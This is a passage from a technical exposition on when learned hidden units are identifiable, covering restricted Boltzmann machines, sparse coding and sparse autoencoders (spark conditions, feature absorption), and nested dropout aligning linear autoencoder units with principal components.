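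Oneto and Vannieuwenhoven (2023), in *Hadamard–Hitchcock decompositions*, extended this to several hidden units. They treat all $K$ of them as one hidden variable with $2^K$ states, which makes $P(v)$ a mixture of $2^K$ components. If there are enough visible units, Kruskal's theorem again determines the components, and the remaining step is to match each component to a combination of hidden states. The visible biases within a component are $b$ plus the weights of the units that are on, so these vectors lie at the corners of a slanted box with edges $w_1, \dots, w_K$. The corners can be labelled consistently in exactly $K!\cdot 2^K$ ways, which are the relabellings already counted.

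For binary units, $2K+1$ visible units are enough. With 784 pixels, the result covers up to 391 hidden units, so only the local result applies to the machine with 500. Both results also assume that $P(v)$ is known exactly and that the model can represent it. Real data are finite and fit the model only approximately, and Montúfar notes that the likelihood can have several local optima of different heights. Two training runs may therefore learn different distributions, and their hidden units may then differ even if each distribution determines its own.

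### Different connections, same distribution

Bresler, Koehler and Moitra (2018), in *Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines via Influence Maximization*, take a much more pessimistic view. They call RBMs "over-parameterized" and write that one cannot recover the connections from the visible data. Their evidence is a set of small examples without biases, in which the units take the values $\pm1$:

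- Two visible units have two hidden units in common, with weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. The effects of the hidden units cancel, and the visible units are independent, as if there were no connections at all.
- Two visible units share one hidden unit. Only their covariance is visible in the data, and it equals $\tanh(w_1)\tanh(w_2)$. Weights of 0.55 and 0.55 give a covariance of 0.25, and so do weights of 1.10 and 0.32.
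- Three visible units share one hidden unit. By symmetry they have only pairwise interactions, so three hidden units, each connecting one pair, can produce exactly the same distribution.

All of this is consistent with the dimension results. Two visible units have three free probabilities, but the machines in the first two examples have eight and five parameters, including biases. In the last example, the machine with three hidden units has 15 parameters for seven free probabilities.

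However, large machines can have the same problem. Suppose a hidden unit in an RBM of any size connects to only two visible units. Its contribution to the free energy takes four values, which a constant, two visible biases and one pairwise interaction can always reproduce. The constant cancels in $Z$ and the machine's own visible biases can absorb the two bias terms, so the unit's three parameters matter only through the strength of the interaction. The dimension results hold for almost every parameter setting, but the exceptions include settings where all but two of a unit's weights are exactly zero.

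Bresler and colleagues are interested in machines with few connections, partly because their dependencies are easier to interpret. In such machines, the exceptions, where the distribution doesn't determine the weights, may be the norm. They therefore try to learn the interactions between the visible units, which the distribution does determine, instead of the weights.

### Ordered and infinite machines

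Côté and Larochelle changed the model itself so that the order of the hidden units matters. Their ordered RBM has an additional random variable $z$ between 1 and $K$. Only the first $z$ hidden units take part, and each of them adds a cost $\beta_i$ to the energy:

$$E(v,h,z) = -\,b\cdot v - \sum_{i=1}^{z}\bigl(h_i\,(w_i\cdot v + c_i) - \beta_i\bigr).$$

The number of participating units can differ from input to input. The cost is $\beta_i = \beta\, s(c_i)$, with the same $\beta$ for all units, so it rises with the bias and a unit has to earn its place mainly through its weights. Summing over $h$ and $z$ gives

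$$P(v) \propto e^{b\cdot v}\sum_{z=1}^{K}\ \prod_{i=1}^{z} e^{-\beta_i}\left(1 + e^{w_i\cdot v + c_i}\right).$$

The first unit appears in every term of the sum and the last unit in only one, so swapping them generally changes the distribution.

During training the machine grows as its units learn one after another from left to right, because the update for unit $i$ contains a factor that shrinks along the row as fewer inputs use the later units. Côté and Larochelle also let $K$ go to infinity. Each untrained unit multiplies its term in the sum by $2^{1-\beta}$, so the sum converges if $\beta > 1$, and a penalty on large weights keeps the number of trained units finite. Because reordering the units no longer gives the same distribution, they call the parameters of the infinite machine "more identifiable".

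They don't discuss the on/off relabelling, which still works for the first unit. Relabelling that unit adds $w_1$ to the visible biases in every term, and the unit is present in every term to cancel the change. Any later unit is missing from some terms, where nothing cancels the change in the visible biases. With three or more units, adjusting the hidden biases can't fix this. The variable $z$ makes the later units tend to be off together, and relabelling one of them would reverse that tendency.

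A machine with only two units is different, because its sum factorizes:

$$P(v) \propto e^{b\cdot v}\left(1 + e^{w_1\cdot v + c_1}\right)\left(1 + e^{w_2\cdot v + c_2 - r}\right), \qquad r = \ln(1 + e^{\beta_2}).$$

This is an ordinary RBM whose second bias is lower by $r$, and we can still exchange its units if we also change the biases. For example, with $\beta = 1$ and biases of $-1$ and 0, we get the same distribution if we swap the weight vectors and set the biases to $-1.10$ and 0.15. With three or more units this generally fails, because changing the biases also changes the penalties, and so the relative sizes of the terms. The claim is therefore right for ordered machines of this size, which generally keep only two of the $K!\cdot 2^K$ relabellings, the one that changes nothing and the one that swaps on and off for the first unit.

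But Peng, Gao and Li (2017), in *On better training the infinite restricted Boltzmann machines*, report that the fixed order makes the infinite machine learn slowly. A newly added unit starts out learning jointly with the units before it, so neighbouring units have similar weights and take a long time to diverge. To fix this, they shuffle the leftmost units at random before each training step. In tests on handwritten digits and object silhouettes, this greatly sped up learning and improved generalization.

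Shuffling works against identifiability because it encourages units that do well in any position. Peng and colleagues also point out that the order of the first $M$ units stops mattering once $z$ is almost never below $M$. All the remaining terms then contain all of these units, so the units behave like an ordinary RBM and their on/off relabellings also become possible again. This could happen without shuffling if the early units become useful enough for nearly every input.

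## When does sparsity determine the units?

We can rotate the hidden units of a linear autoencoder without changing its reconstruction error, but in sparse coding the same rotation usually increases the sparsity penalty. With perpendicular atoms of length 1, rotating the code $(1, 0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(0.71, 0.71)$, which has two active units instead of one. Its L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values) rises from 1 to 1.41.

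But the reverse rotation makes a code of $(0.71, 0.71)$ sparser. A set of atoms therefore gives sparser codes on average than its rotations only if enough inputs use few of those atoms, in enough different combinations. If the data form a round Gaussian cloud, every rotation gives equally sparse codes on average.

Order and sign remain free under either measure of sparsity. Scale also remains free if we only count active units. But we could make the L1 norm as small as we like by lengthening the atoms and shrinking the codes, so L1 objectives limit the length of the atoms.

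### Unique codes for a known dictionary

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent. For example, suppose a dictionary in four dimensions has five atoms, the coordinate directions $e_1, \dots, e_4$ and $v = (1,1,1,1)/2$. Its spark is 5, because any four of the atoms are linearly independent but all five together are dependent.

If $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$, no vector has two different codes with at most $k$ active units. Suppose $Dz = Dz'$ for two such codes. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If it had any, the atoms they multiply would be linearly dependent, which is impossible because $\mathrm{spark}(D) > 2k$. So $z = z'$.

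The condition is also necessary when there are at least $2k$ atoms. If $2k$ or fewer are dependent, we can put half of the terms of the dependency on each side of the equals sign and get two codes for one vector. The five atoms above allow $k = 2$ but not $k = 3$, because $e_1 + e_2 + e_3 = 2v - e_4$. (If all the atoms are independent, codes are unique whatever $k$ is.)

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) point out in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every dictionary in $n$ dimensions meets the condition if $n \ge 2k$. An SAE with 40 active units on 768-dimensional vectors is well within this limit. But checking whether a particular dictionary meets the condition is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

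All this assumes that we know the dictionary. A large spark means that one dictionary doesn't offer two codes for the same input, but another dictionary may also fit the data. In the earlier example, every input has exactly one code in the dictionary of colours and shapes, yet a dictionary of the four combinations fits too. The data are too poor to settle which dictionary is right, because they contain only four distinct points, and any four points can serve as four atoms.

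### Unique dictionaries

How much data would be enough? Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that there are

$$N = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

codes $z_i$, each with at most $k$ active units out of $m$, that settle the matter for every dictionary $D$ that gives such codes uniquely. If some other dictionary with $m$ atoms reproduces all the vectors $Dz_i$ exactly, again with at most $k$ active units each, then it has the same atoms and the same codes up to order and scale (including sign). The rival dictionary does not have to satisfy the spark condition itself.

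With five atoms and $k = 2$ there are 10 pairs of atoms, and the formula gives $2 \cdot 10^2 = 200$ samples, 20 for each pair. We choose the 20 so that no two are multiples of each other. The proof for this case goes as follows:

- A rival dictionary also has only 10 pairs. So among the 20 samples from one true pair, at least two must use the same rival pair.
- Those two samples span the plane of the true pair, so the rival pair spans the same plane. This holds for all 10 planes.
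- Every rival atom belongs to several rival pairs and therefore lies in several of these planes. By the spark condition, two of the planes meet in a line only if their pairs share an atom, and the line is then the line of that atom.

So every rival atom is parallel to a true one. Fewer samples are needed than in this worst case if they are drawn at random. For a given dictionary, three random samples from each pair are enough with probability one, or 30 in all.

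These numbers are useless for large models. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active units there are about $10^{96}$ possible supports, and the theorem requires samples from each. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer cite experiments that needed less data. In one, researchers compressed patches of natural images to half their size with a random matrix and trained a sparse coding model on the result. The learned atoms looked like noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches recovered the edge-like atoms that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images, so the units had stayed the same.

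Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data need not contain every support. It is enough that each atom occurs in the same number of supports and that the supports containing an atom have no other atom in common. If we arrange five atoms in a ring, the five pairs of neighbours meet these conditions, and 55 samples suffice instead of 200.

They also allowed for noise. If the rival dictionary reproduces every sample to within $\varepsilon$, each of its atoms is within $C\varepsilon$ of a true one, up to order and scale, where $C$ depends on the true atoms and codes. This holds only while $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Suppose the samples are the perpendicular atoms themselves. A dictionary that replaces $e_1$ and $e_2$ with their average and a dead unit reproduces each with an error of 0.71, so if we tolerate that much error, the two atoms can merge. Tang and colleagues found that training can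 get stuck in this same solution.

A further extension covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters because nobody knows how many features a real network has. In the ring, each extra atom reduces by one the number of true atoms the dictionary is guaranteed to contain. A dictionary with six atoms must contain at least four of the five true atoms, given enough samples, but one with ten need not contain any.

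### Dictionaries with independent atoms

Much less data is enough if the atoms are linearly independent, which means there are no more atoms than dimensions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) explains this case geometrically. Suppose there are three atoms and each sample uses at most two of them. The samples then lie on three planes through the origin. In cross-section, these planes are the lines through the sides of a triangle, with the atoms at its corners and the samples on the lines. Finding a dictionary means covering the samples with three lines.

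Suppose each side of a second triangle crosses each side of the first, giving nine crossings. If we put a sample at each crossing, every side of both triangles has three samples on it, and both dictionaries reconstruct all nine exactly. This example refuted a commonly used condition by Georgiev and colleagues, under which three samples per plane should have been enough to determine the dictionary.

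Nine samples can be enough if they are placed differently. If four lie on one side, three other lines can't cover them, because each line meets that side at most once, so every solution must include that side. Three more points then fix the next side, and two more fix the last. In general, Cohen and Gillis's result requires on the order of $m^3/(m-k)^2$ well-spread samples for $m$ atoms. If a fixed share of each code is zero, say 10%, that number grows only in proportion to $m$.

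### Minimising the L1 norm

The theorems so far assume a limit on the number of active units, but sparse coding usually minimises the L1 norm, which can select different units. In the example with colours and shapes, the L1 norm was lower for the combinations. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) also gives an example in which the true dictionary is a local minimum but not the global one.

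Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, therefore changed the objective. They fix each unit's total absolute activity over the data and look for the atoms that span the smallest volume. Poe, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, restate the condition under which this recovers the true dictionary, for independent atoms. Let $u_j(i)$ be the value of unit $j$ on input $i$, scaled so that the absolute values of each unit add up to 1. Then every vector of weights $w$ of length 1 must satisfy

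$$\sum_i \Bigl|\sum_j w_j\,u_j(i)\Bigr| \ge 1,$$

with equality only if $w$ picks out a single unit. This extends the 45-degree calculation from one code to a whole dataset, since it requires every mixture of units to have a larger L1 norm than the units themselves.

The condition can hold even when units overlap a fair amount. Suppose two units always have the same strength when active, and each shares a fraction $q$ of its active inputs with the other. If their signs agree on half of the shared inputs, an even mixture has an L1 norm of $\sqrt2\,(1 - q/2)$, which is greater than 1 when $q$ is below 59%. If the signs always agree, the limit falls to 29%, because the difference of the two units is then zero on all the shared inputs.

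*Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) combines the L1 norm and the volume in one objective for dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. If the codes are random, with Gaussian values in the active units, Sun and Huang need a constant times $(m^2/n)\log(m^2/n)$ samples for $m$ atoms in $n$ dimensions. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that is about 220,000 times the constant, which is realistic, so the amount of data is less of an obstacle than the assumption that features are random in this way.

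### Features that occur together

Two features that always occur together violate Garfinkle and Hillar's condition, because every support that contains one also contains the other. If their strengths are always in the same proportion, a single atom can replace both. If the proportion varies, the data determine the plane spanned by the two atoms but not the atoms themselves. Two different mixtures of the atoms can replace them without requiring more than two active units, so more samples of the same kind don't help identify the original atoms.

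Theories of sparse autoencoders exclude such pairs by assumption. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) requires that features occur together only rarely. Nelson and colleagues require that no two atoms always co-occur, and their proof uses a restricted isometry condition, a quantitative relative of the spark condition.

Weaker correlations can also make atoms mix features if the model is allowed too few active units. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this with five known features, one of which was correlated with the other four. The inputs had an average of two active features, but the autoencoder could use an average of only 1.8 units. The atoms for the four features then included some of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation, but there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

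A one-sided dependence is enough to make an atom ambiguous. Suppose a child feature $c$ occurs only when its parent $p$ does, as the word "short" occurs only among words that start with S. For any number $\lambda$,

$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p).$$

If the values are non-negative and $\lambda \ge 0$, both units are active on the same inputs as before, but the child's atom and the strength of the parent's unit have changed. The parent's atom stays fixed because the parent also occurs alone. If the original atoms are perpendicular and of length 1, the cosine between the old and new child atoms is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which is 0.71 for $\lambda = 1$ and 0.45 for $\lambda = 2$. Matching the atoms of two such dictionaries could therefore show a disagreement even though the child's unit is active on the same inputs in both.

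*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves a uniqueness theorem for features that occur in all combinations. It also treats the versions with $\lambda \ge 0$ as equivalent in terms of when each feature is active. This equivalence is enough for detecting a feature, but not for steering a network by adding the child's atom to its activations, because the atom $a_c - \lambda a_p$ would also push against the parent when $\lambda > 0$.

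A negative $\lambda$ can cause a worse problem. If both features have strength 1 and $\lambda = -1$, the parent's unit drops to zero whenever the child is present, and the child's atom becomes $a_c + a_p$. One active unit now replaces two, and with atoms of length 1 the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1.41. Sparsity therefore resolves the ambiguity here by selecting the wrong units. This is the feature absorption described earlier for dog breeds. Peng and colleagues exclude negative values of $\lambda$ by assuming that the child can be arbitrarily stronger than the parent, because a negative $\lambda$ would then sometimes make the parent's new value negative.

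*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proved that absorption lowers the loss and reproduced the effect with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder with four units recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the parent's unit stopped responding to inputs that contained the child, and the child's atom became the sum of both features. The same pattern appeared in an autoencoder trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. A unit that seemed to detect words starting with S did not respond to "short", and another unit contributed the "starts with S" direction instead.

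### Atoms that are too similar

The spark condition depends only on linear independence, so it doesn't distinguish two atoms one degree apart from two perpendicular ones. But replacing one of the similar atoms with the other changes a reconstruction by less than 2%, so a little noise can hide which of them is active.

A common measure of similarity is the coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. It is easy to compute, and the spark is always at least $1 + 1/\mu$, but this bound is often far too low. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, $\mu$ is around 0.5, so the bound guarantees unique codes only for one active unit. The actual spark is 101, which guarantees them for up to 50. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work that fine-tunes the language model itself until its activations are sparse combinations of a fixed set of atoms with low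 coherence.

Under a sparsity penalty, merging similar atoms can lower the loss even without noise. *HiPACE* (2026) considers atoms of the form $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ and all the $r_i$ are perpendicular and of length 1. Each input is the sum of $k$ of these atoms, and every active unit adds $\lambda$ to the loss. The true atoms reconstruct the input perfectly, so their loss is $\lambda k$. Using the single atom $v$ instead leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2k$ but reduces the penalty to $\lambda$, so the total loss is lower if $\alpha^2 < \lambda(k-1)/k$. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, this happens when the cosine between the true atoms is above about 0.93.

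### What training reaches

A uniqueness theorem describes the solutions that reproduce the data, but doesn't guarantee that training will find one. Hillar and Sommer left open whether training converges. A sparse autoencoder may also be unable to produce the sparsest code, because its encoder computes the code in one nearly linear step. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different units on some inputs, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

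According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a sparse autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features, even at its optimum. The exception is extreme sparsity, where nearly every input contains at most one feature. The optimum is then unique and recovers the true features, provided that there are as many units as features and no two features have positive cosine similarity.

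In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on data with known features: 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the right number of units and the right sparsity. The features occurred independently and the spark was large enough, so none of the ambiguities above applied. When all features were equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, limits the number of active units across a whole batch instead of for each input. It found 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other types 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

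TopK's success shows that the equally common features were recoverable from such data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on the number of active units for every input leaves less room for alternative solutions. The failures don't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because those require exact or nearly exact reconstruction and a model that misses a third of the variance is far from it.

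A dictionary can explain a high share of the variance and still have a large error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that in some language models, a few huge activations put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. One dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that component. The component has no unique sparse decomposition, so each training run built it from different units. Removing it before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in a second run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model.

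## How does nesting turn a linear autoencoder's units into principal components?

The units of a linear autoencoder can mix the principal components freely because the loss only measures how well all the units together reconstruct the input. Nested dropout, which Rippel and colleagues introduced to order hidden units, also measures how well the first unit does alone, how well the first two do together, and so on. Mixtures then generally score worse than the principal components.

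Ordinary dropout switches off each hidden unit independently at random during training. Nested dropout instead draws one random number $b$ from 1 to $k$ for each training example, keeps hidden units 1 to $b$, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder reconstructs the input from the units that were kept, and training reduces the reconstruction error. Whenever training keeps unit 5, it also keeps units 1 to 4, but it sometimes keeps unit 1 alone.

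Let $p_b$ be the probability of drawing $b$, and let $L_b$ be the prefix loss, the average squared error with the first $b$ units. On average, the method minimises the nested objective

$$\sum_{b=1}^{k} p_b L_b = L_0 - \sum_{b=1}^{k} q_b\,(L_{b-1} - L_b), \qquad q_b = p_b + p_{b+1} + \dots + p_k .$$

Here $L_0$ is the error without any units, which is the total variance, and $q_b$ is the probability of keeping unit $b$. Each bracket is the improvement from adding one more unit. Since $q_b$ falls as $b$ increases, improvements from earlier units count for more. Rippel and colleagues use a geometric distribution, $p_b = \rho^{b-1}(1-\rho)$, which makes $q_b = \rho^{b-1}$. With $\rho = 0.9$, training always keeps unit 1 but keeps unit 20 only 14% of the time.

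### Why nesting costs nothing here

In a linear autoencoder, the first unit can become more useful alone without making the full code worse. By Eckart and Young's theorem, $L_b$ can't be lower than the variance outside the first $b$ principal directions. If the units are the principal components in order, every prefix loss reaches its lower bound at once. A solution that misses the bound for any $b$ with $p_b > 0$ has a higher total loss, so it isn't optimal.

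Every optimal solution of the nested problem therefore minimises all the prefix losses, including the ordinary loss $L_k$. This makes it an optimum of the standard autoencoder too, as Rippel and colleagues prove in their first theorem.

In the earlier example, the data had variances 4, 1 and 0.25 along the coordinate axes, and the autoencoder had two hidden units. If both prefixes have probability ½, the solutions that used to tie now have different losses:

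| Code | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Nested objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,\ x_2$ | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| $x_1 + x_2,\ x_2$ | 2.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2,\ (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ | 2.75 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| $x_2,\ x_1$ | 4.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

### From prefixes to single units

It takes only a subtraction to get from optimal prefixes to individual units. Let $w_b$ be the encoder weights of unit $b$ and $d_b$ its decoder column, so that the unit adds $d_b\,(w_b\cdot x)$ to the reconstruction. Suppose that every prefix loss is minimal and that the variances are distinct. The first $b$ units then project the input onto the first $b$ principal directions $u_1, \dots, u_b$, and the first $b-1$ units project it onto the first $b-1$. Unit $b$ has to supply the difference:

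$$d_b\,(w_b\cdot x) = \sum_{i=1}^{b} u_i\,(u_i\cdot x) - \sum_{i=1}^{b-1} u_i\,(u_i\cdot x) = u_b\,(u_b\cdot x).$$

So $w_b = c_b u_b$ and $d_b = u_b/c_b$ for some number $c_b \neq 0$. Unit $b$'s activation is the $b$-th principal component times a constant, and its atom points along the $b$-th principal direction. The matrix $A$ that described all the optimal solutions of a standard linear autoencoder must now be diagonal. With 100 hidden units, the number of undetermined entries in $A$ falls from 10,000 to 100. Bao and colleagues give the optimal solutions in the same form.

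The second theorem of Rippel and colleagues is weaker than this. It requires the top-left $b \times b$ block of $A$ to be invertible for every $b$, and its inverse to be the top-left block of $A^{-1}$. Reorderings fail this test, but some mixtures pass. For example, the matrix behind the code $(x_1 + x_2,\ x_2)$ passes because its top-left entry and that of its inverse are both 1, yet this code is not optimal according to the table above. The theorem is still correct because it only gives a necessary condition for an optimum. The equations in its proof imply a stronger result. They make $A$ lower triangular and $A^{-1}$ upper triangular, so $A$ must be diagonal.

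The third theorem removes the freedom of scale by requiring the decoder's columns to have length 1 and to be at right angles to one another. Under this constraint, Rippel and colleagues state, the nested problem has a unique global optimum, which consists of the top $k$ principal directions in order of variance. (The right angles follow from the nested objective anyway, so fixing the lengths would be enough. So would tying the weights, because then $c_b = 1/c_b$.)

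The optimal solution is unique only up to sign, and only if the variances are distinct, because otherwise the best subspace for some prefix is not unique. The proof ends with the diagonal entries of $A$ all equal to 1, but the constraint also allows $-1$, so there are $2^k$ optimal solutions.

Rippel and colleagues say their proofs extend to encoders with sigmoid units, but they omit the details. The extension works only if each prefix has its own offset. A sigmoid unit is never negative, so it can move the reconstruction in only one direction along its atom, whereas a principal component takes both signs. In an ordinary autoencoder, the decoder's offset corrects for this. But a single offset that works for the first unit can't also work for the first two, because the second unit needs its own correction. Tanh units can be negative, so they don't have this problem.

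### Leaving out some prefixes

The subtraction uses two neighbouring prefixes, so both need a positive probability. Suppose there are four hidden units and training keeps only the first two or all four. Subtracting then gives the joint contribution of units 3 and 4, which is the projection onto the plane of $u_3$ and $u_4$. These two units can mix in any invertible way within that plane, as can units 1 and 2 within theirs, but the two pairs cannot mix with each other.

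Leaving out prefix $b$ makes units $b$ and $b+1$ interchangeable, because $q_b = q_{b+1}$ gives an improvement from either unit the same weight. Rippel and colleagues instead describe units $b-1$ and $b$ as interchangeable, which seems to be a slip. With 100 units, using only every tenth prefix leaves ten blocks of ten units and 1,000 undetermined numbers. If only the full code has a positive probability, all the units form a single block and the model is the standard autoencoder.

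Any positive probabilities give the same optimal solutions, however small they are. They do affect how long training takes.

### Other ways to order the units

Oftadeh, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Eliminating the Invariance on the Loss Landscape of Linear Autoencoders*, add up all the prefix losses with equal weights. They present this as the first way to get the principal directions from a standard linear autoencoder without a special optimiser or a separate decomposition step. But Bao and colleagues point out that this loss is the average loss of nested dropout when every $b$ is equally likely.

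Oftadeh and colleagues add an analysis of the whole loss surface. If the decoder has full rank, the gradient vanishes only when each unit is a rescaled principal component. The components may be in the wrong order or include some that aren't among the top $k$, but all such points are saddles. So nesting does not introduce any bad local minima. Most of the mixed solutions that were optimal under the ordinary loss are no longer stationary, and those that only reorder the components are now saddles.

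Kanavati and colleagues warn that summing all the prefix losses can take a lot of computation when there are many units, but this is avoidable if the decoder is linear. The squared error of each prefix expands into products of pairs of units, and the pair $i, j$ appears in the $k + 1 - \max(i,j)$ prefixes that contain both. One can therefore compute each product once and multiply it by that count. Oftadeh and colleagues conclude that the loss and its gradients take about as much computation as those of the ordinary squared error.

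Instead of nesting, one can penalise the weights of each unit by a different amount. Kunin and colleagues had shown that an equal L2 penalty leaves the units free to rotate. Bao and colleagues replaced it with penalties $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2 < \dots < \lambda_k$, all smaller than the variance $v_k$ of the last component. The optimal weights are then

$$w_b = d_b = \pm\sqrt{1 - \lambda_b/v_b}\;u_b ,$$

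and again every local minimum is global. This removes the freedom of scale too, so only the signs are left. The reason for the order is that components with more variance shrink less, so their weights are larger, and larger weights are cheaper where the penalty is small.

In the example with variances 4 and 1, let the penalties be 0.1 and 0.2. The squared lengths of the two atoms are 0.975 and 0.8, and the penalty terms add up to

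$$2\,(0.1\times 0.975 + 0.2\times 0.8) = 0.515 .$$

Swapping the two units changes the sum by only 0.035, to 0.55, compared with a total variance of 5.25. Unlike nesting, the penalties also make the reconstructions slightly worse, raising the error from 0.25 to 0.29.

Bao and colleagues relate this to the linear variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the code during training. If the noise is independent across units, it acts like an L2 penalty that differs between units and adapts to their weights. The units again become principal components, but they can appear in any order because the penalties don't depend on a unit's position.

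The generalized Hebbian algorithm, which Terence Sanger published in 1989, doesn't start from a loss at all. The encoder and decoder share their weights, and the update for unit $b$ is proportional to

$$z_b\Bigl(x - \sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i w_i\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the part of the input that units 1 to $b$ have not yet reconstructed. If the sum ran over all $k$ units, this would be a standard rule that finds only the subspace. Because the sum stops at $b$, no unit is affected by the ones after it. Unit 1 learns as if it were alone and converges to the first principal direction. Unit 2 then learns from what unit 1 leaves over, and so on. Kanavati and colleagues describe all such methods as breaking a symmetry of the ordinary loss, which treats all units alike. In their account, any rule that favours some units over others will tend to line the units up with the principal directions.

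### Why the units are slow to line up

Even when the loss has the right minimum, training may take too long to reach it. Bao and colleagues found that, with both unequal penalties and nesting, gradient descent quickly reaches the right subspace but then takes very long to rotate the units to align with the principal components. The loss hardly changes during this second phase, so someone who watched only the training or validation loss would think that training had finished.

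The loss near a minimum curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and the condition number is the ratio of the greatest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the direction of greatest curvature, so the number of steps it needs in the flattest direction grows roughly in proportion to the condition number. The loss curves sharply when the largest component is rescaled, because this changes every reconstruction. It curves only slightly when two units are rotated into each other, because the full code still reconstructs the input equally well and only the penalties or the reconstructions from a few prefixes change.

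For unequal penalties, Bao and colleagues prove that the condition number is greater than

$$\frac{2(k-1)(v_1 - v_k)\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}(v_i - v_k)}{v_1 v_k}.$$

If the variances are $k, k-1, \dots, 1$, this simplifies to $(k-1)^3(k-2)/k$. The bound is about 2.7 for 3 hidden units, 583 for 10 and 6,173 for 20. They derive a separate bound for nested dropout, $8v_1(k-1)^2/(v_1 - v_k)$, which is 48, 720 and 3,040 for the same variances. Both bounds are lower limits, so they don't show which method is faster.

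Both bounds also assume the best possible penalties or probabilities, and choosing those requires knowing the variances. In a test on handwritten digits, the penalties that were best near the minimum made early training much slower.

The geometric distribution can be far from the best choice. The analysis by Bao and colleagues implies that, for every $b < k$, the condition number of nested dropout is at least

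$$\frac{8v_1}{(v_b - v_{b+1})\,p_b}.$$

With $\rho = 0.9$ and the same evenly spaced variances, this gives about 10,700 for 20 units. For 100 units it gives about 240 million, compared with 79,200 for the best probabilities, because training almost never draws the prefix that would separate units 99 and 100.

### Unit sweeping

Rippel and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained 100 units on small colour images with $\rho = 0.9$. The probability of keeping more than 50 units was about 0.005, and that of keeping unit 100 was about 0.00003, so the last units received almost no gradient.

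Their remedy, unit sweeping, is to freeze each unit once it has converged and continue training the rest. This makes sense because a unit hardly depends on the units far behind it. If training keeps unit $i$, the probability that it also keeps a later unit $j$ is only $\rho^{\,j-i}$. Once the first $j$ units are frozen, drawing a $b$ of $j$ or less no longer updates any unit, so one can draw only larger values. The geometric distribution is memoryless, so the remaining units are then kept with the same probabilities as the full row was at the start. Unit $j+1$ is always present, unit $j+2$ is present 90% of the time, and so on.

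In a linear autoencoder, freezing units is safe if they have converged, because the best first unit is the first principal component whatever the other units do, and once the first $j$ components are in place, the best next unit is component $j+1$. But a unit frozen too early keeps its error, and the later units have to adapt to it.

### Rotating the units directly

Bao and colleagues show that the slowness is not inevitable. Their rotation-augmented gradient starts from ordinary gradient descent on the plain reconstruction error and adds a small rotation of the code at every step. For each pair of units, the angle is proportional to the covariance of their activations, and the direction is such that the earlier unit gains variance. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the code, the rotation comes from the matrix

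$$R = \tfrac12\bigl(\text{upper triangle of } C - \text{lower triangle of } C\bigr).$$

At each step, the method makes the usual gradient update and also multiplies the encoder by $I + \alpha R$ and the decoder by $I - \alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. To first order in $\alpha$, the two factors cancel, so the rotation doesn't change the reconstruction.

In the example, the units $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt2$ each have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance is 1.5. The method rotates them until the covariance is zero and the variances are 4 and 1. If the units started as $x_2$ and $x_1$, their covariance would already be zero and the rotation would not begin. But this wrong order is unstable, so a slight disturbance would start the rotation towards the right one.

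They compared six linear models with 20 hidden units on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. With an equal L2 penalty, the units never lined up with the principal directions. With accelerated gradient descent, the units lined up slowly in the models with unequal penalties or nesting, and faster with the rotation-augmented gradient. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, sped up the slow models considerably, but it can't be combined directly with the rotation.

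A second test used 1,000-dimensional synthetic data and autoencoders with 2 to 500 hidden units. Unequal penalties and the averaged version of nested dropout both scaled poorly compared with the rotation method. With many hidden units, neither reached the target within 50,000 passes over the data, even with Adam.

That target was lenient. For each principal direction, Bao and colleagues took the decoder column with the highest squared cosine, and they set the target at an average of 0.7. Columns that were all 33 degrees off would meet it, even in the wrong order. The failures at large sizes are therefore more serious than they may sound.

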